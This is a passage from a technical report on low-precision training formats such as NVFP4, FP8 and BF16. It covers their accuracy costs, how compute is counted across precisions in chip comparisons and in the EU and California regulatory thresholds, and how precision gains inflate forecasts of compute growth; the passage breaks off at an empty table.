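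Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap with FP8. Switching only the forward pass gave most of the benefit, reducing the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% with only about 6% of the run's computation in BF16.

### How far NVFP4 falls behind BF16

The 12-billion-weight run used an FP8 baseline, so it doesn't show the full loss from leaving 16 bits. Agrusa and colleagues measured that loss directly. They trained two models in three ways, on 1 trillion tokens each time: in BF16, with Nvidia's 2025 method, and with an improved method. The improved method replaces stochastic rounding with random rotations and corrected block factors, which together are also right on average but produce smaller errors. For other numbers, it chooses the better of two possible factors for each block.

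| Model | Loss above BF16, 2025 method | Loss above BF16, improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion weights | about 1.4% | under 1.2% |
| Mixture of experts, 30 billion weights | about 1.2% | under 0.81% |

Identical runs differed by less than 0.07%, too little to explain either the improvement or the remaining gap. Both methods kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the improved method.

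A shorter test would have missed that failure. The ranking of the methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. The evidence for many 4-bit training proposals comes from much shorter runs.

The gap appears smaller in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes what Nvidia believes to be the largest NVFP4 training run so far. The engineers copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. At the end of each comparison, the main run's loss was higher than the copy's, by 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03% respectively. These figures measure the effect of only a brief switch to BF16, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have ended further ahead.

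### Fewer bits as fewer weights

Scaling laws offer a more general way to find the best number of bits. Such a law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's loss from its number of weights N and training tokens D. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models with 3 to 16 bits per number and found that using fewer bits has much the same effect as removing weights:

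loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and the other letters are fitted constants. N_eff is the effective number of weights. The cube is there because the law treats rounding of the weights, of the activations and of the keys and values in attention as three independent losses. (Each has its own γ, and the formula uses an average.)

Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, the product of the number of weights, the number of training tokens and the precision in bits. Halving the bits therefore allows twice as many weights for the same compute and data. The best precision is then the one that gives the most effective weights per bit, regardless of how much compute is available. They estimate this to be 7 to 8 bits. If the model's size is already fixed, the best precision rises slowly with compute.

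In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar law to models trained with a better rounding method. The method applies a Hadamard transform, chooses the scale with the smallest average error and ignores gradients for numbers that rounding has changed too much. The table compares the two laws. The values for Kumar and colleagues follow from the constants in their appendix. "Per unit of cost" assumes, as both papers do, that cost is proportional to the number of bits.

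| Bits | Effective share of weights, Kumar | Per unit of cost, 16 bits = 1 | Effective share of weights, QuEST | Per unit of cost, 16 bits = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

At 4 bits, the first method leaves a model with a fifth of its effective weights, while QuEST leaves it with 70%, which moves the optimum from about 8 bits to about 4. The optimum therefore depends on the rounding method, and better methods can lower it further. The two optima are also defined slightly differently, since QuEST's minimises the cost of running a model that has had plenty of training data.

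Neither law describes the trade-off in a real 4-bit training run. Both are based mainly on runs that used low precision only in the forward pass and kept the backward pass, which is two thirds of the arithmetic, in 16 bits. The models were also small, with at most 220 million weights in Kumar and colleagues' fit (they checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion) and 800 million in QuEST. Measured speed also rises much less than proportionally as the number of bits falls.

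*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) covers floating-point formats, which the other two laws mostly leave out. Based on 366 runs, it estimates that the best precision is between 4 and 8 bits for any training budget from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations. In its scaling law, rounding adds a loss that grows with the amount of training data, so beyond some point more data makes the model worse. For a model with 1 billion weights, that point is 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4.

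The FP4 limit, which corresponds to 400 tokens per weight, looks too pessimistic for current methods. Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model was trained on more than 800 tokens per weight, and its loss stayed within about 1.5% of the FP8 loss. The runs behind the law used round-to-nearest without Hadamard transforms, so they lacked two of the techniques that Nvidia found necessary. But the gap with FP8 widened late in Nvidia's run. The law also implies that training should start with few bits and add more later, which is consistent with Nvidia's finding that finishing in BF16 helped.

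In Wang and Mahoney's theory of stochastic rounding in a simplified network, the effect of low precision depends on the compute budget. In the example they simulate, a thousandfold increase in compute should reduce the error by a factor of 3.2 in exact arithmetic, but only by 2.4 if both the forward and backward calculations use a fixed number of bits. To keep up with exact arithmetic, the number of mantissa bits must grow with the logarithm of the network's width. A network 16 times as wide needs about two more bits in total across the forward and backward calculations, including at least one in the backward calculation.

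Using fewer bits can still reduce error for a given compute budget, because each step takes less compute, which allows a wider network or longer training. In one simulation, rounding to a single mantissa bit reduced the error by 9.7% for the same total compute. The theory supports the general idea behind the fitted laws, but it doesn't show whether 4 or 8 bits is best for a large language model. It describes a far simpler network and assumes that compute falls in proportion to the number of bits.

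### Subtracting the loss from the speedup

A faster format is only worth using if the time it saves exceeds the extra training needed to make up for its higher loss. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the scaling law that Kumar and colleagues extended, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

For a model with 8 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, this gives 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.179 = 2.044. Suppose NVFP4 raises the loss by 1.2%, or 0.025. To make up for that with more data, the last term has to fall from 0.179 to 0.155, which takes

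(0.1793 ÷ 0.1548)^(1/0.28) = 1.69

times as many tokens, and so 1.69 times as much compute. NVFP4 trained 1.59 times as fast as BF16 in Nvidia's test. The net speedup is 1.59 ÷ 1.69 = 0.94, so reaching the same loss would take slightly longer than in BF16.

One of Nvidia's experiments can be used to check the formula. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens, ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's in MXFP4 and 1.5% above it in NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. The formula gives 54% for a gap of one percentage point, so it overestimates the extra tokens needed here. At the measured rate, closing a gap of 1.2% takes 1.36^1.2 = 1.45 times as many tokens, and the net speedup is 1.10. The measured rate is the better estimate because it comes from a recent model of the right size, and others who tried to replicate the 2022 formula found different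 constants.

The same rate gives a break-even point for each format:

| Change of format | Measured speedup | Loss increase that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 to FP8 | 1.33 | 0.9% |
| BF16 to NVFP4 | 1.59 | 1.5% |
| FP8 to NVFP4 | 1.20 | 0.6% |

FP8 is so close to BF16 in accuracy that it probably keeps most of its speedup after allowing for the difference. The step from FP8 to NVFP4 is harder to justify on these figures, because the 12-billion-weight model ended 1.5% behind FP8. Doing the last forward passes in BF16 would have reduced the gap to 0.5%, at which point the speed gain would roughly offset the lost accuracy.

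These estimates combine speeds and losses from different models, so they could easily be wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points. If the gap for very large models is below 0.4%, as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests, NVFP4 would keep a net speedup of about 1.4 over BF16. Faster 4-bit hardware would also help. Nvidia's GB300 runs NVFP4 at six times its BF16 peak, compared with four times on the GB200. A developer who cares only about test scores may not need to close the gap, since the scores show no clear loss.

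### Quantising a finished model

Many developers train in 16 bits and convert the weights to 8 or 4 bits afterwards. This post-training quantisation makes a model smaller and helps it generate text faster. It is also riskier than training at the lower precision, because the weights were not adjusted for the rounding during training.

Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grows with the amount of training. For models trained in BF16 whose weights they later rounded to P bits, the added loss was roughly proportional to

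D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59)

Training on ten times as much data makes the damage from quantisation about three times as large, and each bit removed multiplies it by more than five. Eventually the damage grows faster than the benefit of further training, so a model with more training is worse after quantisation than one with less. This happened in the smallest models tested, at very low precision. The pattern held for three quantisation methods, including two widely used ones. One proposed explanation is that a heavily trained model packs more information into its weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it.

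At 8 bits the effect is too small to matter for any realistic amount of data. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight, such as Llama-3-8B with about 2,000, Kumar and colleagues expect it to become noticeable at about 5 bits and to dominate below that. The threshold is uncertain because their models were much smaller. Panferov and colleagues reported in 2025 that models still lost considerable accuracy when developers converted both weights and activations to 4 bits after training. An 8-bit version of a released model should therefore be nearly as accurate as the 16-bit original, but a 4-bit version needs to be tested separately.

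Letting the model adapt to the rounding during training can reduce the damage. In the later stages of training, DeepSeek-V4's software rounds the experts' FP32 master weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplications. FP8 can represent these FP4 values exactly as long as the block factors don't differ too much, so the existing FP8 programs work without changes. The training step itself gets no 4-bit speedup. But when the model generates answers, including those for reinforcement learning, the software uses the 4-bit weights directly, with the same values as in training.

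Nvidia offers its recent models in both BF16 and NVFP4, so users with enough memory can choose the BF16 original. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists each finished model in both formats.

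## How computing power is counted when precisions differ

A FLOP count gives the number of operations but not their bit width. In an hour at peak speed, an H100 does 0.24 × 10¹⁸ operations in FP32, 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in 16 bits or 7.1 × 10¹⁸ in 8 bits. Anyone who compares chips, or adds up the computing power of a company or a country, has to decide how to count operations in different formats. Analysts count operations at one fixed precision, express each chip as a number of H100s, or multiply the operations by their bit width.

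### Fixed precision, H100-equivalents and TPP

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, use a fixed precision. They collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, added up the advertised peaks of each system's chips without sparsity, and ranked the systems by 16-bit FLOP/s. Summit, the leading system in 2019, had 27,648 V100s, which makes 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and reached 2.0 × 10²⁰, or 57 times as much. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times the correct figure, but the main text has the right ratio, "over 50 times".)

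Pilz and colleagues note that AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8 during those years. Colossus can also work in 8 bits, at twice its 16-bit speed, but the matrix units in Summit's V100 chips have no 8-bit format. When each machine uses its fastest format, Colossus is 115 times as fast as Summit. Comparing machines at a fixed precision is consistent, but it leaves out the speed that chips gain from shorter formats.

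Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit throughput by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It uses 8-bit throughput because the major AI companies now use 8-bit formats widely for training and inference.

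Total processing performance (TPP) is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit width. The H100's TPP is 15,840, whether calculated from its 16-bit rate (990 × 16) or its 8-bit rate (1,980 × 8). The US Commerce Department adopted TPP in its October 2023 export controls on AI chips, and one of the limits was 4,800, just below the A100's 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts, so a manufacturer can't get under the limit by quoting a lower one.

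*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the rapid AI development scenario *AI 2027*, also uses TPP. It counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of silicon, then converts the total to H100-equivalents at about 15,800 TPP each. Dean's H100-equivalents are therefore a different unit from the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales data.

Epoch AI uses TPP in a 2026 series on the price of computing power. For each quarter, it divides the total TPP of all chips sold by the money spent on them. The result is in bit-operations per second per dollar, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit or four 4-bit operations.

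### A Rubin chip in H100s

The conventions give very different results for Nvidia's Rubin, because its speed more than quadruples from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The table lists speeds in trillions of dense operations per second, and the NVFP4 speed is the one Nvidia gives for training.

| Basis of comparison | Rubin | H100 | Rubin in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 4,000 | 990 | 4.0 |
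| 8-bit operations (FP8) | 17,500 | 1,980 | 8.8 |
| Highest TPP | 140,000 | 15,840 | 8.8 |
| Rubin in NVFP4, H100 in FP8 | 35,000 | 1,980 | 17.7 |

Rubin's TPP is 140,000 in both FP8 (17,500 × 8) and NVFP4 (35,000 × 4). Its 16-bit rate would give only 64,000, so a TPP figure for this chip means little unless it is the highest across precisions.

Two other choices would change the result more. Epoch AI's definition of an H100-equivalent allows either FP8 or INT8 as the 8-bit format. Rubin performs only 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, so it would count as an eighth of an H100 in that format. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin in NVFP4, which is the sparse figure for inference. Multiplying that by 4 bits gives a TPP of 200,000, or 12.6 H100s.

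A Rubin chip is equivalent to at most 4.0 H100s for a developer who trains in BF16, and up to 8.8 for one who trains in FP8. The figure of 17.7 is correct as a count of operations, but 4-bit operations are less useful than 8-bit ones, because training in 4 bits gives a higher loss and the software reaches a much smaller share of the chip's peak speed.

TPP corrects for this by counting a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. This ratio is a convention, but it lies between the estimates from two scaling laws, both based on small models. According to the law of Kumar and colleagues, a 4-bit network has 23% of the effective weights of an 8-bit network of the same size. The law for QuEST, a better rounding method, gives 69%.

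The choice of unit can also determine whether a forecast was too high or too low. In April 2025 Dean projected that Rubin would do 6,000 trillion FP16 operations per second, about six times as many as an H100. The chip does 4,000 trillion, so the forecast was 50% too high in FP16 operations. But Rubin equals 8.8 H100s by TPP, the unit Dean uses for the world's total, so the forecast of six was about a third too low.

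### Where the units disagree

Epoch AI says in its notes on the sales data that the choice between bit widths, or between operations and TPP, doesn't matter in most cases, because peak throughput usually rises in proportion as the bit width falls. The table lists figures for five chips, all in H100-equivalents, to test this claim.

| Chip | 16-bit operations | 8-bit operations | Highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
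| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Google TPU v6e (2024) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 (2025) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The units agree completely for the first three chips but not for the GB300, because Nvidia made only its 4-bit arithmetic faster than the GB200's. The GB300 does 15,000 trillion operations per second in NVFP4, for a TPP of 60,000, but its FP8 rate of 5,000 trillion gives a TPP of 40,000.

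Epoch AI's datasets rate the GB300 differently. The sales data use 8-bit operations, which makes one GB300 equivalent to 2.5 H100s. The price series evidently uses the 4-bit rate, which would make it equivalent to about 3.8. That series lists the GB300's performance as roughly 200 times that of the P100 from 2016, which has a TPP of 339. The GB300's TPP is 177 times as high at the 4-bit rate (60,000), but only 118 times as high at the 8-bit rate (40,000).

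The GB300 is also too common to treat as an exception, since buyers spent about $32 billion on it in the last quarter of 2025, more than half of the $60 billion that the series covers. Epoch AI's view therefore holds for chips up to the GB200 and for totals made up mostly of them, but not for the GB300. With Rubin, even the choice between 16 and 8 bits changes the count by a factor of 2.2, so a million Rubin chips are either 4.0 million or 8.8 million H100-equivalents.

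### Counting capacity for inference

All of these units count only arithmetic, but memory often limits how fast a chip can generate text. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits, has a third of the H100's TPP per dollar in Epoch AI's price series. Customers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. Export controls left Chinese buyers with few alternatives, but the H20 also reads from memory faster than an H100, which makes it much better at generating text than you would expect from its TPP.

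In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as raw compute speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents it as a way to compare hardware "beyond FLOP/s". Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give as the reason that inference performance can improve much more than raw compute speed suggests.

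The index estimates, in GB300-equivalents, how much work a chip can do on a fixed workload. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

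Part of the difference comes from the connections between chips. A large neural network has to be spread over several GPUs, which exchange results for every token. Nvidia sells the same generation of GPU in servers of eight (the B300 HGX) and in racks of 72 joined by fast links (the GB300 NVL72). In the index, the rack has 1.9 times the server's capacity per GPU. If the H100s in the comparison also work in groups of eight, the links explain a factor of 1.9 out of the tenfold gap between the index and the 8-bit speeds. That leaves a factor of about 5 for memory and everything else in the model.

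The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the chips running an agent can leave most of both their arithmetic capacity and their memory bandwidth unused because they have no memory left for more conversations. The usual formula for running time doesn't include this limit.

Suppose a model's weights take up 500 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB for the caches of past tokens. Eight B300s, with 288 GB each, have 2,304 GB, which leaves 1,804 GB. The B300s have 3.6 times the memory but room for about 13 times as much cache, so they can hold about 13 times as many conversations of the same length. Storing the weights in half as many bits would free 250 GB, nearly tripling the H100s' room for caches without increasing their operations per second.

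The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested how memory affects the output of identical chips by running 512 coding sessions at a time on eight B300s for eight hours. With only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of the prompt-processing work was recomputing text the system had already processed. Adding shared storage for the caches raised the tokens generated per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7, without changing the hardware's peak FLOP/s or TPP. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows it in a favourable setting.

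Inference capacity also depends on how quickly each user wants an answer. In benchmark results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026, a Vera Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once generated about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it generated about 800 tokens per second, or 161 per user. An index therefore depends on the balance its designers assume between total output and speed per user, and a different balance could change the ranking of chips.

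Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data and found that the capacity of the world's chips for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit compute therefore rose by a factor of 1.8, a gain that counting operations alone would miss.

These figures are modelled for one kind of work. They don't imply that a GB300 trains a model 25 times as fast as an H100, since arithmetic speed usually limits the large matrix multiplications in training. Epoch AI still calls operations per second the most useful measure of a chip. Dean similarly uses TPP to measure the total stock of compute, and memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI agents a company could run.

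Bandwidth isn't a universal measure either. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's LPU, a chip that keeps its data in memory built into the processor. A count of separate high-bandwidth memory would be zero for this chip, although it can move 150 TB of data per second, many times as much as a B200.

### Legal thresholds

Some laws use the number of operations in a training run to decide which AI models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", a count that includes later fine-tuning.

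Neither law weights operations by number format. The EU defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and describes a floating-point number as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. Since FP4 and FP32 numbers both fit that description, a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

Read literally, the EU's definition leaves out integer arithmetic, so a model trained entirely in INT8 or in the 16-bit fixed-point format of Gupta and colleagues would use almost no floating-point operations. California's law counts integer operations too. Developers have little reason to exploit the EU's omission on Rubin, Nvidia's newest hardware, because it is so slow in INT8.

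The number format doesn't change the operation count for a given model and amount of data. At roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations in either BF16 or NVFP4, just below the EU threshold. The NVFP4 version would probably be slightly worse. At the rate estimated earlier from Nvidia's tests, matching the BF16 loss could take up to 1.45 times as many tokens. That would raise the count to 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, for a model of about the same quality.

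Weighting operations by their width, as TPP does, would cause a larger error in the other direction. A 4-bit operation would count as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so the longer NVFP4 run would count as 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the figure for an equally good BF16 model. Developers could then stay below the limit by using fewer bits. The rule would also be hard to apply, because half of the operations in a 4-bit matrix product are additions, usually in FP32. If the aim is to identify capable models, the plain count is better than the weighted one.

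The plain count doesn't reflect how much easier the threshold becomes to reach. The table gives the time that 10,000 chips need for 10²⁵ operations, assuming 40% utilisation in BF16 and 20% in NVFP4. The NVFP4 figure is close to the 22% of the 4-bit peak that Hu's fastest version reached on a GB200.

| Chips and format | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 29 days |
| Rubin, BF16 | 7 days |
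| Rubin, NVFP4 | 40 hours |

A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers as chips improve, and shorter formats speed this up. The European Commission (2025) lists the threshold among the parts of the AI Act that can change, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, describes updating it as a statutory duty of the Commission.

The same note says that companies must monitor their floating-point operations and keep precise records. A developer can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the number of tokens. An outsider who knows only the hardware has to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak throughput of each chip and the utilisation. The peak throughput depends on the format. Suppose 5,000 Rubin chips train a model for ten days. With the utilisation assumed above, they would perform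 7 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 or 3 × 10²⁵ in NVFP4. An outsider who didn't know the format couldn't tell whether the model was above the EU threshold.

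## How precision gains enter estimates of compute growth

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the growth of computing power. Part of that growth came from the switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units, which developers can make only once. A forecaster who treats that gain as part of a steady yearly trend will overestimate future growth, and one who measures speed only in FP32 will leave it out.

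### Growth as a product

The computing power of a developer, or of the whole industry, is a product of four factors:

useful compute = number of chips × speed per chip at a fixed precision × precision gain × utilisation

The precision gain is a chip's peak throughput in the format used, divided by its peak in the reference format. Suppose a developer trained in BF16 on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and now trains in NVFP4 on 50,000 Rubin GPUs at 20%. There are 5 times as many chips, and each is 4.0 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. The precision gain from NVFP4 is 8.75, and utilisation halves. Useful compute has grown by a factor of 5 × 4.0 × 8.75 × 0.5, or about 88. With BF16 and 40% utilisation throughout, it would have grown by a factor of 20.

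The number of chips can keep growing as long as companies can pay for them and factories can make them. Dean expected production to grow 1.65-fold a year until the end of 2027, limited by high-bandwidth memory and by the packaging that connects it to the processor. After that, a shortage of silicon wafers would slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because larger projects take longer and investors prefer to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next.

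Speed per chip at a fixed precision has risen steadily for about two decades because manufacturing has improved and chips have grown larger. It can keep rising as long as those trends continue.

The other two factors have limits. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Precision can be halved only four times between 16 bits and one bit, and accuracy suffers well before the last halving. Adding matrix units to a chip that had none is also a one-time gain, although designers can keep enlarging them.

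### The first price trends and Cotra's forecast

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) gives separate trends for each kind of arithmetic. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated how long the price of a given speed took to fall tenfold. The answer was about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16, and 5 years for FP16 multiply-adds, the operation that matrix units perform. (A later comparison by Epoch AI lists these as 14.7, 10.0 and 6.1 years.)

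The fastest of these trends, a tenfold fall in price in five years, includes the arrival of the tensor core. AI Impacts found that some GPUs with tensor cores cut the price of multiply-adds roughly threefold. Without that gain, the price would fall only about threefold in five years, or tenfold in ten, which matches the trend for FP16 operations in general. AI Impacts also suggested that even the FP16 trend might be a temporary period of catching up, as chipmakers gave more of each chip to 16-bit circuits.

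In the same year, Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a forecast of when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train an AI that could transform the economy. Cotra assumed that "effective FLOP/s per dollar" would double every 2.5 years around 2025, faster than the 3 to 4 years the report gives for 2008 to 2018. The passage, which Epoch AI quotes, doesn't name a number format, and the rate has no separate term for changes of format. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a tenfold improvement in 8.3 years, which falls between AI Impacts' two 16-bit trends. The assumption may therefore include some precision gain, but nobody can tell how much from the rate alone.

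According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending were close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while later estimates are about 200%.

### Epoch AI's trends in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FP32 speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years. For the 91 GPUs with FP16 figures, the doubling time was about 2.3 years. The difference was not statistically significant, so Epoch AI based the rest of its analysis on FP32, for which it had more data.

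This leaves the precision gain out, because a one-time gain can raise a trend line without changing its slope. If every chip ran FP16 at 8 times its FP32 speed, the FP16 trend line would be 8 times higher than the FP32 line but parallel to it. The estimated FP16 doubling time was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years, which corresponds to 60-fold to 7-fold growth in a decade.

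Other estimates reused the FP32 trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used it in one of its methods for estimating the cost of past training runs. If a run used 16-bit matrix units, a cost calculated from FP32 speeds would be several times too high unless the analyst corrected for the difference.

The 2023 hardware survey by Epoch AI measured growth in speed at a fixed precision separately from the gain due to lower precision. FP32 speed per chip doubled every 2.3 years, and moving from FP32 to 16-bit matrix units added a further factor of about 8 on average. Eight is three doublings, so the move equalled about 6.9 years of growth at the FP32 rate. On the H100, where the factor is 15, it equalled about 9 years. This method counts the precision gain once and doesn't extrapolate it, so a forecaster can extend the 2.3-year trend and consider future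 format changes separately.

### Steps hidden inside a trend

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found much faster growth. In their data from the mid-2000s to 2025, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. They argue that matrix units and ordinary cores belong in the same series because buyers benefit from whichever is faster. Nvidia had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so they use FP32 speeds for the earlier chips.

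Their series therefore starts with 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores and ends with 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units. Over 19 years, a doubling time of 1.43 years gives 33 times as much growth as one of 2.3 years. The GB200's 16-bit speed is 28 times its FP32 speed, so the switch to 16-bit matrix arithmetic alone could explain nearly all of the difference between the two trends. The faster rate accurately describes what Nvidia's customers gained, but extending it into the future would require another step of similar size.

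This problem is worse for Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. In Huang's version, GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the law's supporters compare FP16 speeds on older chips with FP4 speeds on newer ones, and they consider it implausible that bit widths could keep shrinking like this.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's 2025 forecast for *AI 2027* projects that the world's computing power will grow about 2.25-fold a year. This is the product of 1.65-fold annual growth in the area of silicon in AI chips and 1.35-fold annual growth in their speed per unit of area. The 1.35-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's historical trend and is equivalent to a doubling every 2.3 years.

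The growth rate of 1.35-fold a year excludes gains from shorter formats. Dean checks it against FP16 speeds. A projected Rubin chip is 6 times as fast as an H100 and 2.4 times as large, so it is 2.5 times as fast per unit of area after three years, which matches that rate. Shorter formats appear only in side calculations. For example, Dean treats a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP as 4 × 10²⁸ in FP8, and assumes 4-bit weights to calculate how many copies of a model fit in memory.

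The growth rate calculated from Rubin's actual speeds depends on the format. If the chip is as large as Dean expected, its speed per unit of area is 1.7 times the H100's in 16-bit and 3.7 times in 8-bit, which is growth of 19% and 54% a year over the same three years. The forecast of 35% lies between the two.

### Bit-operations per dollar

Epoch AI's 2026 series on the price of computing power found that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing power each year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

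The series measures performance in TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length, so a format with half the bits raises TPP only if it more than doubles the speed. On the H100, for example, moving from FP32 to 16 bits increases operations per second by a factor of 15 but TPP by a factor of 7.4.

The main chip with such an extra gain in this period was the GB300, whose TPP is 1.5 times as high in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic. Refitting Epoch AI's published quarterly figures with the GB300 at its 8-bit rate, and everything else unchanged, lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. Nearly a fifth of the measured growth therefore comes from this one chip's extra 4-bit speed, which helps only customers who compute in 4 bits.

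The remaining 40% is almost the same as an older trend. In 2023 Epoch AI found that the FP32 speed per dollar of machine-learning chips grew 39% a year, doubling every 2.1 years. The agreement may partly be luck, since three years is a short period and the figures depend on whose chips people bought. The series prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, so they look cheap next to Nvidia's, whose prices include a large profit margin. Still, these data don't show that underlying progress has become much faster.

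The table extends each rate over ten years, including rates from several sources that only measured the past and made no forecast.

| Source | What it measures | Doubling time (years) | Growth in ten years | Precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | FP32 speed per dollar | 5.1 | 4 | Left out |
| AI Impacts | FP16 multiply-adds per dollar | 1.5 | 100 | Extrapolated |
| Cotra | "Effective" speed per dollar | 2.5 | 16 | Not separated |
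| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32 speed per dollar | 2.5 | 17 | Left out |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 speed per chip | 2.3 | 20, plus one 8-fold step | Counted once |
| Dean | Speed per area of silicon | 2.3 | 20 | Left out |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Bit-operations per dollar | 1.7 | 54 | Partly extrapolated |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed per chip | 1.4 | 127 | Extrapolated |
| Huang's law | Speed per chip in ever shorter formats | 1.1 | 625 | Extrapolated |

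### What happens when a step becomes a trend

If speed per chip at a fixed precision keeps doubling every 2.3 years, it will grow by a factor of 2^(10/2.3), or about 20, in ten years.

Suppose a forecaster looks back over eight years in which chips also gained a factor of 8 from 16-bit matrix units. Spread evenly over those years, that gain is 8^(1/8) = 1.30, or 30% a year. Extrapolating it for ten years multiplies the other growth by 13.5, for a total factor of 274.

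Chips couldn't deliver this gain of 13.5 by shortening numbers in proportion. If speed doubles each time the bits halve, 16-bit numbers would have to shrink to 1.2 bits. The result also depends on how many years the forecaster looks back, which is an arbitrary choice. Over only four years, the same step would have looked like growth of 68% a year, and the ten-year forecast would have been about 3,700.

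A more sensible approach is to estimate what the remaining format changes could add. Moving from 16 to 4 bits raises peak speed fourfold on a GB200, which brings total growth to 81-fold. On Rubin, the same move raises peak speed 8.75-fold, for total growth of about 178-fold.

| Assumption about precision | Precision gain | Total growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
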